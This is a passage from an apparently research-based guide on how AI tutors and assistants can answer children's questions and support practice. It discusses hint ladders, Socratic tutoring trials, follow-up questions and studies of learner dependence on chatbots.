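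Such training may be worthwhile because pupils don't always ask for more when an answer leaves something out. Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, gave 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 six science problems to investigate with an early version of ChatGPT. The pupils often didn't notice when an explanation was vague, and they often stopped without asking a follow-up question. They were working on set problems and may have wanted to finish, so curious children might persist longer. Even so, an assistant shouldn't rely on a child to notice a gap it left on purpose.

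Direct answers do not stop every child from asking more. Of the 63 pupils who tried the *Ask Me Anything* chatbot for between three and ten minutes, 37 asked three questions or fewer, but one first-grader asked 21. *Ask Me Anything* does not compare the chatbot with one that prompted children to think, so it cannot show whether prompting would have led to more or fewer questions.

*What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) examines curious questions from AI models in detail, but it concerns adults. It distinguishes questions that invite thought, such as "What else might explain this?", from questions that serve the task or the conversation, such as "Would you like me to continue?" The study covered four large collections of conversations, in one of which people had written the assistant's replies. Only 17% to 28% of the assistants' questions invited thought.

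After such a question, users' next messages tended to contain more signs of reasoning. The questions may not have caused this, because they were most common in conversations about research and arguments, where users are likely to be reasoning already. The researchers compared similar conversations to try to account for such differences, but some remained. Over five later messages, they found no reliable difference in how often users expressed curiosity.

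Borah and colleagues then showed 50 American adults a series of messages, each with three possible replies: a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curious question. Participants usually preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curious question as the reply that would make them want to continue. They were less receptive to questions when the user had asked for an explanation, as a child does when asking why the sky is blue.

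None of the replies gave an answer and then asked a question, so participants could not choose the combination that would suit many children best. The direct answer was also always listed first, which may have won it some votes. Wanting to continue is a measure of interest, but the study didn't test whether a curious question helped anyone understand more.

### Three ways to end an answer

After explaining to a seven-year-old how air makes the sky look blue, an assistant could stop there or add one of three endings.

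**The assistant can say what its answer leaves out.** For example, it might add, "That's why the sky is blue in the daytime. Sunsets are a bit different." This addition is the closest equivalent to the interrupted lesson, and it takes one sentence. It fails if it is too vague to follow up, as in "There's so much more to learn about the sky!" It also fails if the child asked for the missing part, because the assistant is then withholding the answer while appearing to give it. The addition must also be true, because an assistant that calls everything a mystery will mislead children about what scientists know.

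**The assistant can suggest something to look at or try.** The child could stir a few drops of milk into a glass of water and shine a torch through it in a dark room. From the side, the water looks slightly blue, while the light that comes out at the far end looks yellow or orange. This gives the child something to investigate, as the children in the toy experiments had. But a child in the back of a car can't try it, and too much milk will turn the water plain white. The assistant could also spoil the activity by describing exactly what the child will see. Asking "What colours can you find?" leaves more to discover. If an activity would involve heat, chemicals or looking at the sun, the assistant should suggest something else.

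**The assistant can end with one question that its answer has made possible.** After explaining why the sky is blue, it might ask, "The moon has no air. What colour do you think the sky is there?" A child who has understood the explanation can work out that nothing would bounce the blue light around, so the sky would look black. They could not have worked this out before hearing about the air. This ending fails if the child feels tested, if the assistant never confirms the answer, or if the question becomes a habit. In a small trial by Borah and colleagues, a model instructed to ask questions when needed asked one in 96% of its replies.

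Some questions only prolong the chat. A child can say yes to "Do you want to hear another amazing fact?" without thinking about the sky at all. "I know a secret about rainbows. Shall I tell you?" is worse, because it makes stopping feel like missing out. Such questions will score well with developers who judge an assistant by the length of its conversations, and Borah and colleagues warn against using their work to optimise for longer chats. An offer to simplify the explanation is different, because a child who didn't follow it may need an easy way to say so.

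One way to tell the difference is to imagine the child putting the tablet down right after the question. A child who has just heard about the moon's sky still has something to think about, and one who has tried the torch and milk can show a parent. The promise of another amazing fact gives the child nothing unless they come back to the screen. If the child says "OK, thanks" after the explanation, the assistant should let the conversation end.

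## Giving hints and asking guiding questions

When a child brings a practice task, the assistant asks guiding questions before giving the answer. A pupil who types in 5/6 − 1/3 needs help that leaves them some of the work, because a chatbot that simply supplies solutions can make pupils worse at working alone, as an experiment in Turkish high schools found. A hint ladder gives this partial help in five steps.

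1. Ask for an attempt: "What have you tried so far?"
2. Find the gap, meaning whatever the pupil has misunderstood or left out.
3. Give the smallest hint that would let the pupil take the next step.
4. Give more help after each failed attempt.
5. Give the full solution after a set number of hints, or sooner if the pupil is getting frustrated, and then offer a similar exercise.

The attempt comes first because different mistakes need different hints.

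| Pupil's answer to 5/6 − 1/3 | Likely gap | First hint |
|---|---|---|
| 4/3 | Subtracted the tops and the bottoms separately | "You took some away from 5/6. Is 4/3 more or less than 5/6?" |
| 4/6 | Changed the 3 to a 6 but left the 1 alone | "You turned 1/3 into 1/6. Which would be the bigger slice of cake?" |
| 3/6 | None, but the pupil could simplify | "That's right. Can you write it with smaller numbers?" |
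| "I don't know" | Not yet clear | "What does the 6 on the bottom of 5/6 tell you?" |

If the pupil wrote 4/3 and the first hint doesn't help, the assistant works through these steps in order, stopping as soon as the pupil can carry on alone.

| Help | What the assistant writes | What is left for the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| First hint | "You took some away from 5/6. Is 4/3 more or less than 5/6?" | Seeing that 4/3 can't be right, and finding out why |
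| Second hint | "Sixths and thirds are different sizes, so it's hard to take one from the other. What could you change 1/3 into?" | Choosing sixths, converting and subtracting |
| Third hint | "Draw a bar with three equal parts, then cut each part in half. How many sixths make one third?" | Reading 2/6 off the drawing and subtracting |
| Solution | "One third is the same as two sixths. So it's 5/6 − 2/6 = 3/6, which is 1/2. Now try 7/8 − 1/4." | A new exercise |

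The new exercise gives the pupil a reason to read the solution properly. Its answer is 5/8, and a pupil who has only learned to "change it into sixths" will get stuck.

The choice of three hints is a judgement and has not been tested. The assistant should skip the remaining hints if the pupil writes "just tell me" a second time, gives two replies in a row like "idk", or says there's no point. This sequence of hints is only for pupils who have already been introduced to common denominators.

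*SocraticRepair* (Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang, 2026) describes a programming tutor that classifies each message before responding. After a wrong answer, it asks again or gives a hint. If the learner is confused, it simplifies the current step, and if the learner asks a question, it answers and then returns to the problem. That last rule is easy to forget when writing instructions for a Socratic tutor. A pupil who asks what "denominator" means needs a definition, and asking "What do you think it means?" would only delay them.

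### Two turns for a curiosity question

A direct answer remains the safer choice for a question like "Why does ice float?", which doesn't need a series of hints. If a developer still wants the child to think first, or the child likes guessing, the assistant can ask one guiding question and explain in its next message.

The first message should contain a clue, so that the child has something to reason from:

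> "Here's a clue. Water takes up more room when it freezes. Why might that help ice float? You can guess, or say 'tell me'."

The second message responds to the guess and then explains, whatever the child wrote.

| The child's reply | How the second message begins |
|---|---|
| "Because it's lighter" | "Yes, it's lighter for its size." |
| "Because it's got air in it" | "Ice often has air bubbles in it, and they help a bit. But ice with no bubbles floats too." |
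| "Because it's cold" | "It is cold, but a cold stone would still sink." |
| "Tell me" or "dunno" | No comment is needed |

The explanation can be the same in all four cases: "Water spreads out when it freezes, so a cupful of solid ice weighs less than a cupful of water. Things that are lighter than water for their size float."

The words "tell me" matter because they let a child who doesn't want to guess get the explanation without having to invent something.

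### Guiding adults to correct their mistakes

*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), published in November by Michael Asher, Meng Cao and Paulo Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University, reports an experiment in which Socratic tutoring taught people more than an explanation did. The researchers had doubted that the tutoring would be worth the time it takes, and before the experiment they recorded a prediction that it would teach no more than an explanation.

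They gave 400 American adults a short online lesson in writing equations about fences. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. All the participants had failed a similar question at the start. They attempted three practice problems and, after each attempt, received one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers assigned at random:

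- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a general explanation
- the same explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about the participant's own mistake
- a chat with a language model that asked guiding questions.

One participant began the dog problem with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the total would be without a gate, and the participant correctly gave 2x + 2y, but then went back to the first equation because "we don't need that side". This showed that the participant thought the gate took up a whole side of the yard. The tutor asked whether it took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

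An ordinary computer program checked the equations and counted the tutor's replies. For the first six replies to a participant who hadn't solved the problem, the program prompted the language model to ask questions and withhold the answer. After that, it prompted the model to give and explain the answer. Developers could do the same for exercises with a definite answer, so that they don't rely on a language model to count replies or judge whether 3/6 equals 1/2.

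Participants then took a test without help.

| | Correct equation | General explanation | General and personal explanation | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of the practised problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| A related problem nobody had practised | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| A problem combining several skills | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Time spent practising | 6.8 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 7.3 minutes | 13.3 minutes |
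| Frustration, from 1 to 6 | 3.13 | 3.23 | 3.05 | 2.53 |

On the skills they had practised, participants who received Socratic tutoring scored 0.24 SD higher than the average of the two explanation groups, which puts the average tutored participant above about 59% of those groups. The tutoring made no detectable difference on the other two kinds of problem. Even with adults, the tutor led participants to a correct answer after only 131 of their 206 errors (64%), so a series of hints needs to end with the solution.

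The learning gain is less secure than it looks in the table. It was barely statistically significant (p = .048), and participants took the final test straight after the lesson. The group that gained more had also spent almost twice as long practising, and Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the other groups might have done as well or better if they had spent six more minutes on problems. The experiment also can't show whether the gain came from the questions, the chance to try again, or the tutor's encouraging manner.

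The lower frustration is a stronger result (p = .002), even though the researchers had expected people to find the extra effort a burden. But the participants were adults who were paid to finish. A nine-year-old with a worksheet may have less patience for six guiding questions, so the fractions ladder has three hints.

The experiment has little bearing on curiosity questions because nobody had asked about the fences. For anyone who writes explanations, its most surprising result is that explanations didn't reliably work better than the correct equation alone. That may be because a learner can compare two equations and spot the difference. A child who asks why ice floats has nothing similar to compare.

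### A classroom trial with a human checking each message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a seven-week trial of a closely supervised Socratic AI tutor with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. LearnLM is a Google model with extra training for teaching, and Eedi is an online maths platform. When a pupil got the first question in a short unit wrong, the platform provided help.

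The researchers assigned 91 pupils to receive a pre-written hint about their mistake and 74 to tutoring by text chat. The platform then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, change or replace it before the pupil saw it. Supervisors sent about three quarters of the drafts unchanged and later found five factual errors across all 3,617 drafts.

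| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a second try at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct on the next unit's first question | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| 95% interval for the next unit's first question | 54.2% to 58.2% | 55.8% to 65.4% | 61.1% to 71.2% |

The first question of the next unit is the better measure of learning, because pupils answered it without help and it covered a new topic. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers calculated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, so a small advantage for human tutors is still possible. The trial wasn't designed to show whether any difference lasts.

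Pupils did much better when they retried the question after either kind of tutoring than after a single hint, as one would expect if a first hint is often too little. The comparison somewhat favours tutoring, though, because the researchers counted pupils who cancelled a chat before it began as having received a hint. The pupils who stayed to talk may have been more willing to work.

The supervisors' edits are as useful to developers as the scores. The most common reason for editing a message was pace (44.3% of edits). Typically, the pupil had already found the right answer, but LearnLM's message continued the discussion. All five tutors interviewed raised this problem. One imagined a pupil's response to being asked again to explain a correct answer: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest in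 the question.

LearnLM's instructions may partly explain this. It was instructed not to give pupils the answer, and the instructions suggested that it could "dig deeper" when a pupil already knew the answer, in case it was a lucky guess. It was also instructed to let pupils leave when they asked, but a frustrated pupil may not ask. Human supervisors often decided when to stop the questioning, and a child using an assistant at home would have no supervisor. The trial is therefore evidence for guided questioning when an adult controls the pace, not for leaving a child alone with a Socratic tutor.

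Lucky guesses are a problem, and Kopytskyi and colleagues guard against them more strictly. Their programming tutor keeps asking questions until the learner has shown that they understand every point in its plan, even if their code already works. But they tested it on simulated students, who can't get bored and give up. With a child, one new exercise is a quicker way to tell understanding from luck, because a pupil who guessed 1/2 is unlikely to guess 5/8 as well.

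### A tutor that waits to be asked

In the trials with fences and on Eedi, the tutor appeared after a pupil made a mistake. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the online-learning organisation Khan Academy, mostly waited for pupils to write to it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Within each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included other maths software. Khanmigo was set to offer hints and questions without giving answers.

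Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year in maths. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. These figures include pupils who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. For pupils who took part throughout the second year, the researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 SD.

Earlier research found similar gains from Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low didn't compare Khan Academy with and without Khanmigo, so Khanmigo could account for anywhere from none of the gain to a modest part of it. They think most of the gain came from practice, largely because pupils used Khanmigo so little. In the second year, 96% of the pupils whose records they could match wrote to it at least once. But the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which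 they made a mistake.

| Kind of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer or something similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest group, replies containing only a number, is hard to interpret. Such a reply could come from a pupil who isn't trying, but it is also the natural answer to "How many degrees is that?"

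A tutor that waits to be asked may help less because asking for help is difficult. A pupil who has just got a question wrong has to recognise that they don't understand why, decide that it's worth finding out, and put their confusion into words, while going on to the next question takes one click. The pupils who most need help may find this hardest, and those in the trial were below grade level. They also knew that Khanmigo would answer with more questions. Sal Khan, Khan Academy's founder, told the education news site Chalkbeat that the study had highlighted "how much motivation matters".

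In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat open by default soon after the page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Pupils still had to start the conversation. If the tutor starts it by asking about a mistake the pupil has just made, such as "Is 4/3 more or less than 5/6?", the pupil has something easy to answer.

In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea by building AI help into a practice program that required pupils to master each exercise. This combination produced the most encouraging results on a delayed test, but they were only marginally significant and mostly concerned material the pupils had practised. So there is some reason to think that a tutor should step in after mistakes, but no good estimate of how much difference it makes. Comparing the 0.24 SD from the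 fence experiment with Khanmigo's 0.06 to 0.08 wouldn't provide one, because the adults were tested on the exact skills they had just practised, while the Tennessee pupils took a general maths test at the end of each term.

This matters most to developers whose assistant accompanies a set of exercises, because a child who pastes a homework question into a general chatbot or asks it why ice floats has already asked for help.

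### What a child hears in "Are you sure?"

Tutors often respond to an answer with a neutral question to avoid revealing whether the answer is right, but young children may take the question as a sign that they are wrong. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this in four experiments with four- and five-year-olds.

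In most of the experiments, a child guessed which of two cups had a sticker inside. The experimenter had either looked inside the cups or made clear that she hadn't. She then asked, in the same neutral tone, "Is that your final guess?" and let the child choose again. When she knew where the sticker was, 62 of 112 children changed their answer, compared with 31 of 112 when she didn't. The children had learned nothing new about the cups, so the difference must have come from what they thought she knew.

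Their reasoning makes sense if adults are quicker to say "yes" than "no". The researchers checked this in recordings of mothers talking to children aged two to six. Among the answers that mothers followed up and that the researchers could judge right or wrong, mothers responded with a neutral question to 8% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones. A child who thought an answer equally likely to be right or wrong, and who had noticed this pattern, could work out the probability of being wrong after a neutral question:

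0.35 ÷ (0.35 + 0.08) ≈ 0.81

Only 20 of the answers were wrong, so the 0.81 is rough, but the pattern would have to be very different for the question to be uninformative.

An assistant that seems to know everything is like the experimenter who has looked. If it asks "Are you sure?" only after mistakes, the question is a vague way of saying "no". If it also asks after correct answers, it may talk some children out of them. A pupil who has correctly written 1/2 for 5/6 − 1/3 might decide that 4/3 was right after all. From the changed answer, the assistant would then learn more about the effect of its question than about what the pupil understood.

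It is better to say whether the answer is right and then ask about it: "Yes, it's 1/2. How did you work it out?" After a mistake, "Is 4/3 more or less than 5/6?" is more useful than "Are you sure?" because it gives the child a way to check. If the assistant needs to know how confident a child is, it can explain that it asks everyone this, whether they're right or wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues advise teachers to make the purpose of such questions clear, and they cite an earlier study in which four-year-olds changed their answers less when they were given a reason for repeated questions.

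The effect may be weaker for older pupils and for children who have a reason for their answer, since the children in the experiments were only guessing. It also concerns a second question about an answer the child has already given. "What's your guess?" comes before the child has answered, so it can't suggest that they were wrong.

### How guiding questions go wrong

A pupil can learn to guess from the tutor's reactions instead of working through the problem. The pupil might offer 2/6, then 4/6, then 1/3, each within a few seconds and without a reason, and wait for the tutor to sound pleased. Oreopoulos and Low give a paraphrased exchange about the area of a triangle in which a pupil supplies one pair of side lengths, is told to look again and supplies another. That pupil may have seen the mistake or may just have tried different numbers. Asking "What does the 2 stand for?" or setting a new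 exercise would help the tutor tell which. A tutor that only says "Look again" encourages guessing, because guessing takes less effort than thinking.

Endless questioning is easier to spot, because the pupil's replies shrink to "ok" and "idk", or the tutor is still asking for explanations three messages after the right answer. In another paraphrased Khanmigo exchange, a pupil asked for the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in doing it again. This is a fair objection if the exercise counts towards a score and the pupil has lost the mark. The assistant should then give the solution and offer a new exercise that the pupil can still get right.

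A hint phrased as a question can also leave the pupil no real reasoning to do. A six-year-old could answer "If 1/3 is 2/6, what's 5 take away 2?" without knowing what a fraction is, yet a pupil who answers it appears to have solved the exercise. The usual sign of this problem is that the pupil gets several final steps right, then fails the next exercise when nobody converts the fraction for them. Before sending a hint, the assistant can check what the pupil would still have to do, as in the last column of the ladder. Kopytskyi and colleagues note that even strong general-purpose models tend to reveal solutions too early, and benchmarks for answer leakage can measure how often a particular model does so.

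When a series of hints always ends in the answer, pupils are tempted to rush through it. They ask for hint after hint without trying anything in between, or type "idk" until the solution appears. The assistant can discourage this by asking for something small before each new hint, such as a drawing or the first line of working. But a pupil who has no idea how to begin will behave in much the same way, and refusing that pupil further help would be withholding too much. When the assistant can't tell whether a pupil is stuck or rushing, it should show the full solution to a similar exercise and ask the pupil to try the original again. For example, it could work through 3/4 − 1/2 for a pupil who is trying to solve 5/6 − 1/3. This gives a stuck pupil a method to follow and still leaves a rushing pupil the original exercise to do.

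## Avoiding dependence on the assistant

People who worry that children will depend on AI may mean any of three problems. Each needs its own measurement, because a child can have one without the others.

| Problem | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Not learning the skill | A pupil gets a page of fractions right with an assistant and fails similar ones in class | Test everyone without help, ideally days later, and compare with pupils who practised without the assistant |
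| Giving up sooner | A pupil who used to spend five minutes on a hard exercise now skips it after one | Take the help away and record how long people try, or how often they skip |
| No longer asking oneself questions | A child who used to wonder why the moon was out in the daytime has stopped noticing it | Show children something puzzling with no assistant present, and count their questions, guesses and attempts to find out |

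A pupil may give up at once despite knowing how to find common denominators, or try for ten minutes without ever having learned the method. Lack of skill and lack of persistence are hard to separate in practice, though, because people also skip exercises they can't do. Researchers therefore need to know how able the participants were before they received help.

Counting the questions a child types won't show whether the child is still curious. A child who asks the assistant less may be asking a grandparent instead, and one who asks it thirty questions a day may be more curious than before.

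### Adults who lost their AI help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured both skill and giving up in three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults. Some participants could use OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar while they practised, and the rest worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as giving up because pay didn't depend on the answers and wrong answers carried no penalty.

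| Final three problems | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fractions experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second fractions experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading experiment | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In the first fractions experiment, 354 adults practised on 12 problems, which progressed from ones as simple as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones like (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. On the final problems, those who had used the AI scored 0.45 SD lower than those who had not.

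Part of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded people. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would usually fail this check when working alone, but could pass it by copying from the AI. This check and a test of attention removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone (26%) but only 6 of the 191 who had the AI (3%).

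To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a quarter of the people in each group can't do fractions and solve 10% of the final problems, while everyone else solves 75%. If the check removes all the weaker people from the group working alone and none from the AI group, the first group will average 75% and the AI group about 59%, even if using the AI made no difference to anyone.

Liu and colleagues designed the second fractions experiment to remove this flaw. Before any practice, 667 adults tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to exclude about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, then took it away before the final problems, so that both groups lost a form of help.

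The gap in problems solved was much smaller this time, at 0.20 SD, but still statistically significant (p = .019), while the gap in skipping was not significant (p = .24). This experiment is the largest and fairest of the three, so it gives the best estimate of the effect on fractions. Its evidence that people did worse after using AI is stronger than its evidence that they gave up sooner.

In the reading experiment, 201 participants answered practice questions for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Some had AI for the first five questions and others did not, and then everyone answered three alone. Those who had used AI solved significantly fewer of the last three and skipped significantly more. The researchers also counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the text in that time.

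### Taking answers and taking hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Main use of the AI | People | Solved alone afterwards | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group, which had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

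The participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the result doesn't show that answers caused the damage or that hints prevented it. Someone who wanted to finish quickly might ask for answers and also skip the last problems, and would have skipped them without any AI.

The results for people who had an AI but ignored it show that such differences existed. They practised without help, much as the comparison group did, yet solved 89% of the final problems against 77%. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have raised their scores by that much, so they were probably better at fractions, or more motivated, from the start.

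The four groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the beginning, which is some evidence against this explanation, but three one-step exercises are a weak test of who will persist with a three-step one. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get hints or answers. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison as not necessarily causal and leave open whether a Socratic AI would avoid the problem.

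They suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner after using AI. One is that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels slow. The other is that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Both are plausible, but the experiments didn't test them.

A simpler explanation is that people were annoyed at losing, without warning, something that could do the whole exercise for them. That is a bigger loss than a few solutions they had already read. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted until the next day.

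### A chatbot during maths practice

The best-known evidence from pupils is an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in 2024 in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and pupils practised it, then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice questions.

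The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. One group had its textbooks and notes. Another also had an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, with instructions to help solve the problem and follow the pupil's wishes. The third had a version with instructions to give hints but never the full solution. For each problem, teachers had given this version the correct answer, common mistakes and advice on responding to them.

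| Average score | Textbook and notes | Unrestricted chatbot | Hint-giving chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

Each figure in the chatbot columns is the textbook group's average plus the researchers' estimate of that chatbot's effect. Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group during practice and 17% worse in the exam. The exam difference is 5.4 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD, which is close to the result of the second fractions experiment with adults. Pupils with the hint-giving chatbot did 127% better during practice, but their exam scores did not differ significantly from the textbook group's.

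To find the reason, Bastani and colleagues asked the unrestricted chatbot the pupils' most common question, "What is the answer?", ten times for each practice problem. It was right only 51% of the time. If its mistakes had misled pupils, the pupils should have done worst on the exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong. The researchers found no good evidence of this, although the mistakes clearly lowered practice scores. They concluded that pupils were copying answers without learning from them. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on these problems, but pupils could copy its answers just as easily.

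The pupils did not notice the harm. Those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Asking users therefore can't show developers whether an assistant is teaching anything.

The experiment is strong evidence that an unrestricted chatbot can reduce what pupils learn from practice. It is weaker evidence for hints alone, because the hint-giving version also had correct solutions and the teachers' advice. Pupils also had a reason to copy, since practice scores counted towards their grades. The hint-giving version never revealed a solution, so the experiment did not test a series of hints that ends with the solution.

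The tutor more than doubled practice scores, so avoiding harm is a modest achievement. A later trial suggests that the choice of exercises deserves as much attention as the help the tutor gives. According to the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung gave all the students in the trial the same AI tutor but personalised the sequence of questions for some. Those students scored about 0.15 SD higher on the final exam.

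### Reading and finding things out

A curious child is more like a pupil reading about a new subject than one practising maths. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026) studied 14- and 15-year-olds at seven schools in England. Each pupil read two short history passages, one about apartheid in South Africa and one about the Cuban missile crisis. All the pupils used a chatbot for one passage. For the other, some only took notes, while others took notes and could also use the chatbot. Three days later, they took a surprise test, and the researchers analysed 344 pupils' results.

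Pupils who took notes on one passage and studied another with the chatbot scored an average of 10.8 out of 20 for remembering facts from the first and 8.8 for the second. For understanding, they averaged 4.9 and 4.0 out of 12. Taking notes as well as using the chatbot raised scores by much less over the chatbot alone, about 0.7 points for facts and 0.3 for understanding. Copying may be one reason, because about a quarter of the pupils who did both took most of the wording of their notes from the chatbot's replies. As in Turkey, pupils misjudged what had helped them. They rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes, and more of them preferred it.

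None of the pupils simply read a passage, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot did harm. It may have helped less than note-taking but still been better than just reading. The chatbot also used GPT-3.5, which was already dated when the pupils tried it in 2024.

The pupils' messages are more relevant to curiosity than their test scores. About 90% of the pupils asked at least once for more information or a deeper explanation, and these requests made up nearly half of the 4,929 messages. One pupil asked "why did it take so long to free nelson mandela", and another asked why America was afraid of communism. The test covered only the passages, so a pupil who learned why Mandela stayed in prison got no credit for it. Kreijkes and colleagues acknowledge that note-taking may have helped pupils master the passages, while the chatbot may have helped them explore further.

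An experiment with undergraduates suggests that such exploring can teach people something. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. All then took tests without help, immediately and a week later. Students who had used AI scored 0.25 SD higher, and the advantage lasted the week. Contractor and Reyes attribute part of it to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

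The difference from the Turkish result makes sense, because the undergraduates needed information they didn't have, and the AI supplied it. The Turkish pupils had just watched a teacher explain the topic and needed to practise it, but the unrestricted chatbot did the practice for them. But the undergraduates were adults in a supervised session, and they had an essay in which to use what they found, unlike a child who is told why cats purr.

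### When an adult takes over a young child's task

The closest experiment with young children involved no AI. Julia Leonard, Allyson Mackey and colleagues tested four- and five-year-olds in *Children Persist Less When Adults Take Over* (2021). When an adult stepped in and solved a hard puzzle for them, children gave up sooner on a different task afterwards than children whom the adult had taught without taking over.

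Unlike the studies of AI, this research involved young participants and measured persistence directly. It is also a strong analogy for practice tasks. An assistant that writes out the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 while a pupil is halfway through the problem takes over in much the same way. The child may conclude that the adult, or the assistant, doesn't expect them to manage alone.

Mackey's advice to parents shows that the result applies differently to a child's own question. "Do not step in until your child asks for help," Mackey told the LA School Report, an education news site. A child who asks why the sky is blue has asked for help and is not in the middle of a puzzle. Mackey also warned against leaving children to struggle for too long, because a frustrated young child is very hard to re-engage.

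Mackey sometimes looks busy with a book or the dishes while a daughter does a puzzle or homework, so that the girl is slower to interrupt and keeps trying for longer. An assistant is never busy, but it can give a pupil a similar reason to keep going on a practice task by asking "What have you tried so far?" If a child asks about the sky, delaying the explanation would achieve nothing, because the child has no task to work on in the meantime.

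### Whether these findings apply to curiosity questions

The harm in these studies came from help that replaced something the learner could have done. A seven-year-old who asks why cats purr wasn't going to work it out alone, so a direct answer replaces very little reasoning the child could have done.

Older experiments also support Jirout's point that asking a question prepares a child to learn the answer. Ross and Balzer (1975) and Ross and Killey (1977) put children from first to fifth grade in pairs and let them take turns asking an experimenter about pictures. The children remembered the answers to their own questions better than the answers to their partner's, even three days later.

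Some curiosity questions, however, arise in the middle of a task. Suppose a five-year-old whose block tower has just collapsed asks, "Why does it keep falling over?" The child wants to know, but is also building something and could test an idea in seconds. Giving complete instructions for a stable tower would be a way of taking over. The assistant can give the reason and leave the building to the child: "It tips over when too much of it sticks out past the bottom block. Which block could you move?"

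The worry that instant answers will form bad habits applies to all curiosity questions. Mishra and Henriksen (2025) develop a version of it in *Curiosity Paradox*. They distinguish curiosity that drives people to explore from curiosity that seeks quick closure, and question whether making curiosity easier to satisfy will deepen learning. They offer an argument but no data.

No finished study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether children ask fewer questions, or explore less, after an AI has answered the ones they had. The experiments in which teaching narrowed preschoolers' exploration used toys and a human teacher, and lasted minutes. Several newer projects come near the question without answering it:

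- *Explanatory Talk in Children’s Conversations with GPT Chatbots* analyses a six-year-old's spoken conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot's usual replies tended to close the subject, and different instructions led to more accurate explanations and more meaningful follow-up questions. This is one child, and the follow-up questions came within the same conversations.
- *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) describes children testing AI toys by asking a question again, changing it, or trying a counterexample. These children plainly hadn't stopped questioning what they heard, but they had come to test the toys, and the researchers did not compare them with children who hadn't used AI.
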